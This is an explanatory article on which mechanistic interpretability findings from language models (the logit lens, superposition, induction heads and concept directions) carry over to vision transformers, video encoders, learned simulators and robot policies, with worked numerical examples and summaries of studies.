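# Which mechanistic interpretability findings from language models hold in vision and world models

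## What was found in language models, and what would count as finding it elsewhere?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network computes internally. Researchers examine the network's weights, which training fixes, and its activations, the numbers it produces while processing one input, and try to connect both to what the network does. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the field to vision research by Zeiler and Fergus. In 2014 they visualised the filters of AlexNet, an image classifier, and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. Researchers later turned to the transformer networks behind chatbots, and most of the field's best-known results now come from language models.

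Four of those results have become standard tools or working assumptions: the logit lens, superposition, induction heads, and the idea that concepts are directions in a network's activation space. Researchers have since looked for all four in networks that process images, video and robot camera feeds, with mixed results. This matters in practice because anyone who wants to inspect a robot's control network today starts with tools made for language models.

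### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries, and the first step swaps each token for a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. From there on the model keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes two things and adds both to it:

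h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Since layers only ever add, the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus the sum of everything the layers have written so far. A researcher can therefore ask what one component contributed to the total. It also means that a vector from halfway through the model has the same length as one from the end, so that a tool meant for the last layer will at least run on an earlier one. (Real models also rescale the vector before each step, which makes the sums slightly less clean.)

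Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and in each head every token produces three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares a token's query with the tokens' keys and turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the value vectors in proportion to those weights and writes the result into that token's residual stream. In most language models attention is causal, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

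Feed-forward layers process each token separately. They expand the token's vector into a larger set of neurons, apply a simple nonlinear function to each neuron and project the result back down. In the usual rough account, which Barez and colleagues also give, attention moves information between positions, while feed-forward layers transform it and retrieve stored facts.

The output head, a single matrix after the last layer, turns the final residual vector into one score for each vocabulary entry. Training adjusts all the weights so that the token that really came next gets a high score.

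### Four findings from language models

The logit lens dates from 2020, when the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's output head to the model's intermediate layers. This gave a guess at the next word from each layer, and the guesses usually improved from layer to layer. Researchers still use the method for a quick first look, though early layers often give nonsense. A later variant, the tuned lens, fits a small correction for each layer.

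Superposition is a proposed explanation for why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained toy networks that represented more features than they had dimensions by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, have since recovered millions of fairly specific features from large language models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in those models as a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to unrelated things without superposition, and dictionary methods can return readable features even when there is no superposition.

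An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, so that after "A B C A B" it raises the score of "C". Elhage and colleagues described these heads in 2021. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues linked their sudden appearance during training to a jump in the model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, called in-context learning. The copying mechanism is well established in small models, but the claim that it explains how a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt is now weaker. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different heads in twelve language models and found that this ability depends mainly on other heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task.

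The oldest of the four ideas is that a concept corresponds to a single direction, along which it grows stronger or weaker. It was familiar from word vectors in 2013, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector near "queen", and Park and colleagues formalized it for large language models in 2024. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every concept corresponds to a direction, from a weak one, in which some do. Several kinds of experiment support the weak version, but there are good counterexamples to the strong one. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

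### What changes when the tokens are not words

A vision transformer has almost the same architecture. It cuts an image into squares, flattens the pixels of each square and multiplies them by a matrix to get a patch token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 32 by 32, gives 49 patch tokens. Many models add a CLS token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image and gathers information about the whole image for the final output. Video models make tokens in the same way from blocks that span a few frames. Robot policies usually combine patch tokens from one or more cameras with the words of an instruction, and often with readings from the robot's joints.

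*Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024), a forum post that introduced a software library for this kind of work, lists differences from language models. Two of them are directly relevant to the four findings.

Images, unlike text, have no built-in vocabulary. A yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", and nothing in the image settles which. The 1,000 labels of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, serve as a makeshift vocabulary for classifiers, but they leave out most of what a picture contains. This limits the logit lens, which can only return entries from the output head's list. The logit lens is even harder to apply to a robot policy that outputs movements in centimetres, because those outputs aren't labels at all.

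In vision models, every patch token can usually attend to every other, so there is no earlier or later token and "copies what followed it" has no plain meaning. Joseph concluded that induction heads in vision, if they exist, would have to look different from those in text.

The training objective also differs. A language model learns to predict the next token at every position, so every position passes through the output head during training. In a typical image classifier only the CLS token does, so if the head gives a sensible output for a patch token, it was not directly trained to do so. Objectives vary far more in vision than in language, and Joseph left open whether different objectives produce different internal structure.

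These differences are more convention than principle. Some image models generate patches one at a time in a fixed order with causal attention, as language models generate words, and so do some learned simulators. If a finding fails in an ordinary image classifier but holds in a causal image model, token order may be the reason.

### The models, and what each learns to predict

Most of the evidence comes from a small set of networks, nearly all of them open for anyone to download.

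| Family | Model | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | ViT | One label out of a fixed list, often ImageNet's 1,000, usually from the CLS token |
| Image–text encoders | CLIP (OpenAI) | Which caption in a batch belongs to which image |
| Image encoders without text | DINOv2 (Meta) | The output of a slowly updated copy of itself, given a different crop of the same image or an image with patches hidden |
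| Video encoders | VideoMAE | The missing pixels of a clip with about nine tenths of its blocks hidden |
| Video encoders | V-JEPA 2 (Meta) | The vectors, not the pixels, that a slowly updated copy of itself assigns to the hidden blocks |
| Learned simulators | IRIS | The next frame of an Atari game as a string of discrete image tokens, plus the reward and whether the game ends |
| Learned simulators | DIAMOND | The next frame of a game as pixels, by removing noise step by step, given past frames and actions |
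| Robot policies | OpenVLA | The next movement as seven discrete tokens, each one of 256 bins |
| Robot policies | pi-0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | A short run of continuous movements, and in words the next step of the task |
| Robot policies | GR00T (NVIDIA) | A short run of continuous movements |

OpenVLA, pi-0.5 and GR00T are vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. VLAs usually start from a model already trained on images and text. OpenVLA keeps its language model's output head and reuses 256 rarely needed vocabulary entries to represent movements. In pi-0.5 and GR00T, a separate network called the action expert generates the movements by refining random noise. IRIS and DIAMOND are world models, which predict how an environment will change, here in response to a player's actions. IRIS uses a causal transformer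 over a learned vocabulary of image tokens, so its structure is close to a language model's. DIAMOND is a convolutional network without the patch tokens described above.

The more a network has been exposed to language, the weaker the evidence it provides that a finding from language models is general. A VLA contains a language model, so a finding that recurs there may have been inherited with the weights. CLIP learned from captioned images, so its image encoder may have a direction for "dog" because the captions used the word. DINOv2, VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2's video encoder learned from images or video without text, so a finding that holds in them is much stronger evidence of a general property.

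### Probing, patching and steering

An image classifier might label a photograph of a cat and a dog "tabby cat". There are three common ways to investigate what happened inside the classifier.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on a model's activations. For example, a researcher could collect the CLS vectors from a middle layer for many photographs of cats and dogs, fit a linear boundary between the two groups, and test it on new photographs. If the boundary separates them, the difference between cats and dogs is decodable at that layer, but the network may not use it. A probe can rely on anything in the activations that correlates with its labels, and images contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to the answer.

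Activation patching tests whether a model uses a component's output. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the component's activations from the first run into the second and checks whether the model's output changes. Suppose that the score for "dog" is 2 in the cat run and 10 in the dog run, and that copying one head's output from the dog run into the cat run raises the score to 8. The patch has then recovered (8 − 2) / (10 − 2), or three quarters, of the difference. Joseph found that, for a picture of a cat and a dog, patching the output of a single attention head in layer 11, at the CLS token only, changed the answer from tabby cat to Border collie. The attention pattern suggested that this head had collected information from the image patches showing the cat's ears and face. Joseph listed as an open problem whether the same head decides the answer for other pictures of both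 animals.

Patching is harder to do well on images than on text. In a sentence, one can replace "Paris" with "Rome" and leave everything else unchanged. There is no equivalent swap for a photograph, and crude alternatives such as blanking out or blurring a region may give the model an input unlike anything in its training. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at MIT, Rudman said there was little causal work on models that combine images and text because effective ways to corrupt an image were lacking, and presented a corruption scheme meant to address this.

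Steering changes activations during a run, usually by adding a vector. Here one could subtract the average cat vector from the average dog vector and add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream. If the answer moves to "dog", the direction affects behaviour. Steering needs no matched pair of inputs, which makes it attractive for robots. But adding a large enough vector can take the activations well outside their normal range, which makes the change in output weak evidence about what the model does without steering. Adding a random vector of the same length as a control helps show how much a change of that size affects the output regardless of direction.

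### Four grades of replication

It is easy to say that a finding "transfers" and hard to say what that means. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when a claim about one model should hold for another, and that it first needs an account of what makes two circuits the same. That paper compares language models with one another, including copies that differ only in their random starting point. Barez and colleagues draw a related line between models that arrive at the same algorithms and models that arrive at the same internal representations, and find more support for the first. The step from text to images or movements is longer than either of these comparisons, and a coarser scale is enough for it:

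1. Readable output: the method runs on the new model and returns something a person can interpret.
2. Same pattern: what it returns has the form seen in language models, such as predictions that sharpen with depth.
3. Use: an intervention shows that the model relies on the structure for its output.
4. Prediction: knowledge of the structure lets someone foresee what the model will do in conditions that played no part in finding it.

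Readable output is the easiest result to get, and it depends as much on the method as on the model. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, concluded that methods from language models extend "with moderate adjustments" to models that handle both images and text. Extracting complete circuits from these models was still an open problem when they wrote.

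A method from language models can work on other kinds of model yet find a different pattern. In language models, intervening on one layer at a time has located factual recall in the middle feed-forward layers. Lin and colleagues describe similar work on image generators that found concepts such as artistic style spread across the layers of the image-making network, though concentrated in the part that encodes the text prompt. Probing has shown a smaller difference. The upper layers of language models mostly encode abstract meaning, whereas studies of vision-language models suggest that the middle layers capture the overall relation between image and text, and the upper ones often lean towards local detail or the text.

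Evidence that a model uses a component varies in strength. A component is necessary if the behaviour degrades without it, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour alone. Researchers seldom show both for a small set of components. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. They also complain that many papers report chosen examples and omit simple baselines. Joseph's result on the cat-and-dog head is evidence of use, but only for one photograph.

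A safety inspector would care most about the prediction grade. To meet it, a finding from one set of images, rooms or tasks must still hold in another, and ideally it can be used to predict failures. Correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee this, because other parts of the network may compensate when conditions change, and an intervention that works on one model or task may have no effect on another.

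A finding can meet a later grade before an earlier one. For example, steering along a direction sometimes changes a robot's behaviour even though nobody has checked what that direction does in normal operation. A patching experiment can also show that a vision model relies on a mechanism with no counterpart in language models.

### The dispute over separate work on vision

Joseph argued in the post that interpretability of images and other non-language inputs was "crucial" for safety because advanced AI systems would handle many kinds of data and research outside language lagged behind. Some replies disagreed, and the exchange is still a good statement of the options.

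One commenter agreed that studying a variety of domains was a reasonable way to spread research bets, but found "crucial" an odd word when mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. The commenter compared this to fusion power, where plants will eventually have to be built in many countries, but there is no reason to study construction abroad before anyone has a working reactor. The commenter thought researchers should first get the methods working on text, and occasionally check that vision poses no special obstacle. As a test of usefulness, the commenter proposed that the methods should be able to beat existing ones at some specific task, at least in a test bed. Joseph mostly agreed and said that the criticism might change how the project was presented.

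A second commenter defended work on images for a different reason, which was that researchers might learn things from it about networks in general that are harder to learn from text. Image models are far smaller than comparably capable language models. For some of them, such as networks that compress and reconstruct a picture, the correct output is known exactly, while nobody knows the ideal probabilities for the next word of a sentence. The commenter also suspected that researchers are led astray when they study language, because it is already divided into named concepts. They look for the circuit that identifies indirect objects because grammar has a term for them, and may overlook useful concepts that have no name. Joseph went further and suggested that language might be the special case.

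The two commenters were mostly answering different questions, one about what is urgent and the other about where general lessons are easiest to find. The sceptic's guess that vision doesn't need methods of its own has held up fairly well for readable output, where Lin and colleagues found that moderate adjustments suffice. It looks less safe for induction heads, which depend on the order of tokens, and for the logit lens, which depends on a vocabulary. The demand for practical usefulness applies to both text and vision, and is close to a demand for prediction. Another reply cited in-context learning as a former black box that interpretability had successfully explained. The sceptic doubted this, and another participant agreed that induction heads seemed to be a big part of the explanation but was "still fairly confused" about both them and in-context learning.

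## Can a vision model's intermediate layers be read through its output head?

Of the four findings, the logit lens is the easiest to try on images because it needs only the output head that a model already has. In an image classifier, it produces class scores from the CLS token or a single patch token at an intermediate layer. It is hard to tell whether these scores reflect what the model has computed by that layer or a mismatch between the layer and the head.

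### Why the head can work on an earlier layer

Let h_ℓ be a token's residual vector after layer ℓ, and F_k whatever layer k adds to it. In a model with L layers,

final scores = Head(Norm(h_ℓ + F_ℓ+1 + … + F_L))

where Norm is the rescaling before the head. The logit lens leaves out everything the remaining layers would add:

logit lens at ℓ = Head(Norm(h_ℓ))

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation. Leaving out the remaining layers does little harm if they only make small corrections in the coordinates that the head expects, but the lens can miss information that those layers move from one direction to another.

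An invented example shows the problem. A classifier has two layers and three classes. The vector for a patch over a dog's ear has three numbers, x, y and z. The example omits rescaling to keep the arithmetic simple. The head scores cat as 2x, dog as x + 2y and car as −x − y, and does not use z. After layer 1 the vector is (1, 0.2, 1). Layer 2 adds z to y, which gives (1, 1.2, 1).

| Invented scores | Cat | Dog | Car | Top class |
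|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | −1.2 | Cat |
| After layer 2 | 2.0 | 3.4 | −2.2 | Dog |

After layer 1, z already contains the evidence for the dog, but the output head can't use it until layer 2 moves it to where the head can read it. The logit lens therefore shows a cat at first and a dog only after layer 2, which makes it look as if the evidence for the dog first appeared in layer 2.

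Real language models show similar drift. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of the residual stream change steadily with depth, and often sharply at the last layer. The lens also systematically favors some words. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word probabilities differed from those of the final output by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. In some other models, the lens often returned the word the model had just received instead of predicting the next one.

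The tuned lens's correction for each layer consists of a matrix A and a vector b:

tuned lens at ℓ = Head(Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts A and b until the result matches the model's own final output rather than the true next word, because a correction trained on true answers could learn things the model hasn't. In the invented example, A would learn to add z to y, and the lens would return "dog" after layer 1. Belrose and colleagues found the tuned lens less biased than the logit lens and closer to the final output. They also found that the directions in the residual stream with the most influence on the tuned lens tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output when removed.

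A lens trained to match the final answer, as the tuned lens is, can hide the steps that lead to it. Barez and colleagues cite evidence from Gurnee and colleagues that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained matrix with a derivative. The derivative measures how much the final vector changes, on average over many texts, when the vector at layer ℓ changes slightly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens is the special case in which this derivative is the identity matrix, as if the later layers passed everything through unchanged. In the example, the derivative includes the copy from z to y, so the Jacobian lens already gives "dog" its final score of 3.4 after layer 1.

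*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) traces some of the inspiration for the tuned lens to vision research by Alain and Bengio, who in 2016 used linear probes to extract predictions from the middle layers of convolutional image classifiers.

### Reading patches as ImageNet classes

The most thorough test on image classifiers is by Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. They applied the head to every token at every layer of seven vision transformers, using five images per class from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with outlines of the objects. For each token they computed a class identifiability score:

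identifiability = 1 − (rank of the correct class, counting from 0) / (number of classes)

In the invented example, "dog" ranks second of three classes after layer 1, for a score of 0.67, and first after layer 2, for a score of 1. With 1,000 classes, second place scores 0.999 and a random ranking averages about 0.5, so mean scores can make results look better than they are. The identifiability rate is stricter because it counts only tokens whose correct class ranks first.

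| Variant | What distinguishes it | Patch tokens with the correct class first, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 32-pixel patches, 12 layers | 60.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 16-pixel patches, 12 layers | 67.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 16-pixel patches, 24 layers | 72.6% |
| MIIL | Pretraining on cleaner labels | 78.5% |
| CIFAR100 | Only 100 classes | 90.4% |
| Refinement | Extra module that aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.6% |
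| GAP | Head receives the average of the patch tokens, not the CLS token | 52.1% |

Random rankings would give 0.1 per cent, or 1 per cent for CIFAR100. So the lens works on patch tokens, although in most of these models the head never received patch tokens during training. The GAP variant did worst, even though its head does receive the average of the patch tokens, perhaps because only that average has to indicate the right class, so individual patches can vary.

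In all seven models, the mean score rose with depth for both CLS and patch tokens, with more variation among the patches. The correct class emerged in earlier layers for patches showing the object than for background patches, though both scored high in the deepest layers. For the models tested on ImageNet-S, the share of images with at least one patch that ranked the correct class first was higher than the model's classification accuracy. Having dozens of patches per image makes a chance match more likely, but a network with random weights produced significantly fewer such images.

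Vilas and colleagues then intervened on ViT-B/32 to find out where the class information in patches comes from. When they set all attention between different patches to zero, the identifiability rate fell from 60.7 to 0.1 per cent. Blocking attention between the patches and the CLS token left it unchanged, so patches build up class information from one another rather than copying it from the CLS token. They also deleted patches from the input. Without the background, the rate for object patches fell from 71.9 to 44.7 per cent. Without the object, 38.7 per cent of background patches still indicated the right class, down from 56.2 per cent, so the model has evidently learned which surroundings go with which class.

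These interventions explain how the readable pattern arises, but they don't show that the model uses it. In a classifier with a CLS token, the patch vectors after the last layer have no effect on the answer, because the head takes only the CLS token. The high rates in the table are therefore evidence only that the information can be decoded. Vilas and colleagues found better evidence of use by calculating how much the CLS token's score for a class would rise if it attended more to a given patch. When they removed up to 60 per cent of the patches, starting with the least important by this measure, accuracy stayed the same or improved.

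They also trained linear probes for every token position and layer. In some inner layers the probes decoded the class more accurately than the lens, but the probes' scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the model's decision. This is a useful warning about probes, though the comparison was uneven because the lens-based ranking took account of the CLS token's attention and the probe-based ranking didn't.

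The architecture affects whether a patch token still describes its own patch. In *LookHere*, Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues (2024) applied the class head to patch tokens to map the objects in an image without further training. They compared ways of encoding patch positions in otherwise identical models. Their own method, which limits most attention heads to a fixed field of view, beat a widely used alternative by at least 22 per cent on mean intersection over union, a standard measure of overlap with the true outlines. They argue that the alternative did worse because unrestricted attention in the deeper layers mixes patches so thoroughly that the vectors lose their link to a location. In that case, the class may still be readable from the tokens even though the map is wrong.

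### Finding the layer where the right class first appears

The lens can also compare two versions of a model. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses "adversarial" to mean ordinary pictures with added blur or noise, not images designed to fool a network. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a ViT-B/16 for each of three strengths of blur and three of noise, using 10,000 images per copy. On new blurred images, accuracy rose from 64.9 per cent for the original model to 75.3 per cent for the copy trained on the strongest blur. Training on blur barely improved accuracy on noisy images, and training on noise barely improved accuracy on blurred ones.

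They then applied the classifier head to the CLS token at each layer and recorded the first layer at which the correct class had the highest score. On corrupted images, this layer came earlier in the fine-tuned models than in the original, more clearly for blur than for noise. All versions gave the correct class about the same probability in the early layers, but the models trained on the strongest corruption gave it a higher probability than the others in the middle to late layers.

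Fine-tuning may have made the model recognise blurred objects sooner, or it may instead have aligned the middle layers with the output head, as if z in the invented example had moved to y one layer earlier. A plain logit lens can't separate these explanations, but a tuned or Jacobian lens might. The average also leaves out images for which the correct class didn't rank first at any layer. Gao and colleagues say further work is needed to establish whether a mechanism for the improvement is in the layers where the curves diverge.

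### Pictures in place of labels

Nobody knows which properties outside ImageNet's labels would need their own probes, or how many. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) replaced the list of classes with an image generator, Kandinsky 2.2, which can draw a picture from the output of a 48-layer CLIP image encoder.

The simplest version gives the generator a vector from an intermediate layer instead of the final one. Toker and colleagues introduced this technique, the Diffusion Lens, for text encoders in 2024. On eight ImageNet photographs, the generated pictures started to resemble the input around layer 30, whereas text encoders had given meaningful pictures from the start. The technique worked poorly on single attention heads, many of which produced similar pictures with little relation to the photograph.

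The Diffusion Steering Lens isolates what one head contributes directly to the output. The encoder processes the photograph once and an image of random noise once. In the noise run, the head's output x* is then shifted strongly towards its output x from the photograph:

x_new = x* + 100 · (x − x*)

All later heads and feed-forward layers keep the outputs they produced for noise, so the change doesn't affect them. Whatever the generator now generates should come from that one head.

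Takatsuki and colleagues tested the pictures in two ways. They first disabled heads one at a time. Heads whose pictures resembled the photograph tended to matter more to the encoder's output, though this relation was weaker with the simple Diffusion Lens. Disabling some heads whose pictures resembled the photograph well made little difference, probably because other heads compensated. In the second test, the researchers pasted an object, such as a flower, onto a photograph and had a vision-language model pick out the heads whose pictures showed the object. Disabling these heads moved the encoder's output back towards that of the original photograph. This shift was larger than the shift from disabling the same number of other heads chosen at random, and close to the shift from disabling heads that a search had selected directly by their effect.

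Unlike most logit lens work, this provides evidence that the model uses the information. The pictures call for more caution. Multiplying a head's contribution by 100 can show what kind of thing the head adds, but not how much, and it may distort the content. The generator has also learned to draw plausible pictures, so it may add details that were never in the vector. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge both problems in substance. They did not examine patch tokens, and their method needs a generator already trained on the encoder's output, which most vision models don't have.

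### Image tokens inside a language model

Vision-language models seem to offer a way around the short list of classes. A small network called a connector maps the patch tokens of a vision encoder into the input space of a language model, which processes them together with the question. The logit lens can then apply the language model's head to these image tokens and return ordinary words. In one example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), image tokens covering a plate produced no useful words in the early layers, but produced "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. Tokens covering a hat and a bowl in the same test produced the right word almost from the beginning.

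The logit lens fails more often than such examples suggest. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen vision-language models and had GPT-5 judge whether any of the top five words fitted the image region. Its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators. Averaged over models and layers, the logit lens gave a fitting word for 24 per cent of image tokens, and the tuned lens did no better. Their own method gave one for 68 per cent. It compares each image token with vectors that the same language model produces for words in the middle of real captions, so it doesn't use the output head.

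One of their examples suggests why the head does badly. In an image containing written text, the logit lens gave "potato" for a patch where the caption comparison gave "couch". A language model's head scores what comes next, which may differ from what is in the patch. A classifier's head avoids this conflict because it scores what is in the image.

Training adds to the problem. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) note that the usual training objective scores only the words of the answer, so nothing directly keeps an image token tied to its patch. They report that maps made with the lens often look poor in newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. To fix this, they added a training term that, for example, rewards the word "cat" on patches inside a box around a cat and penalises it elsewhere. The maps became much sharper,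 but the added term directly trains the model to produce such maps, so they are little evidence of how the model represented the cat before.

Even when the output head gives a sensible reading of intermediate layers, that reading can mislead about where in the model an object is recognized. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only the connector. For a photo of a dog on grass, the logit lens gave "grass" nearly everywhere in the early layers, and "dog" began to overtake it on the dog's patches only in the middle layers. This suggests that the language model gradually identifies the dog, but with the Jacobian lens, the same patches gave "dog" from layer 12. A linear probe could already separate object from background in the connector's output,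 with a score of 0.96 where 1 is perfect, and all 78 layers of the language model improved that score by at most 0.03. Lee and colleagues conclude that the vision side supplies the concepts and the language model mostly translates them into its vocabulary.

*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) describes earlier claims that image tokens align with words only in the middle layers, but also newer evidence that they do so in early layers. At least part of this disagreement seems to come from the choice of lens.

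For a pure vision model, this evidence is indirect at best, because the words come from a vocabulary that the vision encoder never had, through a connector trained on captions. Krojer and colleagues found that tokens from DINOv2, which learned without text, were about as readable as CLIP's after passing through a connector. DINOv2's vectors therefore contain information that a small network can turn into words, but this doesn't mean that DINOv2 has anything like a prediction that it refines from layer to layer. Krojer and colleagues also didn't test whether the readable tokens affect the combined model's output.

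### Encoders without a vocabulary

The final outputs of DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2 are vectors whose entries have no names. One could apply the last step to an earlier layer and measure how close the result is to the final vector, but the result couldn't be read as words or class names.

A linear classifier trained on a finished encoder may not be equivalent to an output head trained with it. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) used the Jacobian lens to calculate, for each class, the direction in an intermediate layer that most raises its score. In 19 ImageNet classifiers trained without text, adding a class's own direction to every patch raised that class's score by 13.5 nats relative to the others. (A nat is a unit of log odds, and 3 nats multiply the odds by about 20.) The arrangement of these directions also somewhat resembled that of the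 corresponding words in language models. With a trained classifier on top of DINOv2 or its successor DINOv3, the arrangement matched language models less well than when the encoder's layers were random, scoring 0.140 against 0.174 on a measure of shared nearest neighbours. The match was worse in larger encoders.

That test measures agreement with language models, not whether the substitute head names the right class, so it doesn't rule out the repair. It does suggest that intermediate layers become organised around a head's outputs only if the head is trained together with all the layers.

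Researchers mostly train a separate linear probe for each layer and property instead. With these probes they found, for example, that information about physical plausibility peaks in the middle layers of some video models. Probes need labels, and they find only the properties researchers choose to test. If the encoder is part of a vision-language model, researchers can also use a version of the Jacobian lens described in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026). It differentiates through the connector and the whole language model to assign words to patches inside the vision encoder. These words describe how the patches affect the language model's answer, which may differ from their role in the encoder on its own.

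### When the lens transfers

The logit lens works on a vision model if the model has a head with named outputs and training shaped the intermediate layers through that head. ImageNet classifiers meet both conditions, and the lens shows the same pattern in them as in language models, with the right answer rising through the layers. For patch tokens, each vector must also still correspond to its place in the image after attention has mixed the patches. The layers must also share the head's coordinates. If they don't, the answer's late appearance in the logit lens may be an artefact, and a Jacobian lens is the better check.

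Even under these conditions, the lens shows only what can be decoded. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked answer, and that information the model relies on may never rank at the top. Murphy and Brostow's steering result is the best sign that class directions in the middle of a vision transformer influence the answer, although the vector they added was large, about as long as a typical patch vector.

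Among robot policies, the logit lens can be applied to OpenVLA, which has a language model's output head, but not to the action experts of pi-0.5 and GR00T. Researchers have also read the feed-forward weights of some robot policies as words.

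## Do vision models pack in more features than neurons, and can sparse autoencoders separate them?

The logit lens can only return labels from a model's output head, and most vision encoders don't have one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its own list of features from a model's activations, without labels. Researchers usually train SAEs because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Inspecting neurons one at a time is then misleading, so researchers need another way to separate the features. The evidence for superposition in vision models is older than the evidence in language models, but it has been seriously disputed since October 2026.

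### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that a layer has only two numbers with which to represent three features of an image patch: a dog's ear, a wheel and a brick wall. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

ear = (1, 0)

wheel = (−0.5, 0.87)

brick = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read one feature, a later layer multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The same calculation on two different features' directions gives −0.5, so each feature affects the readings of the other two, an effect called interference. A ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, can remove some of it.

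| Features present | Activation | Readings (ear, wheel, brick) | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Ear and wheel | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the ReLU removes all the interference. With two, the right features still show up in the readings, but at half strength. With all three, their directions cancel, so none of them can be recovered.

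Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. If each appears independently in half of all patches, two or more occur together in 50 per cent of patches, and the layer would probably do better to represent two features properly and drop the third. If each appears in only 1 per cent of patches, two or more occur together in 0.03 per cent, so the third feature would rarely interfere with the other two.

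*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were common, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four of them, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

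A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A layer with several hundred dimensions could therefore hold many thousands of rare features with little interference between any two of them. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what would generalise from their toy models to real networks.

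### Vision had polysemantic neurons first

In the worked case, the first of the two numbers changes with all three features: ears, wheels and bricks. A researcher who studied only that number would call it polysemantic. Researchers described such neurons in image networks before they did so in language models. The best-known one, in the convolutional image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) also described a car detector in that network whose output appeared to spread, one layer later, into neurons that mostly detected dogs. The paper introduced superposition as the explanation.

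The toy models came two years later, and SAEs for language models a year after that. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) traces the underlying idea further back, to Olshausen and Field, who in 1996 explained the responses of cells in the visual cortex as a code in which few cells are active at a time. So part of this finding came to language models from vision research, but how well it was established in vision is still an open question.

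Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, a layer might have two neurons and only two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons react to both features because the features are at an angle to the neurons, but the feature directions are perpendicular to each other, so a later layer can read each feature without interference. In Elhage and colleagues' formal test, a layer is in superposition if WᵀW has no inverse, where W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. This is always the case when there are more features than dimensions. However, the test requires a complete list of the model's features, which nobody has for a real network.

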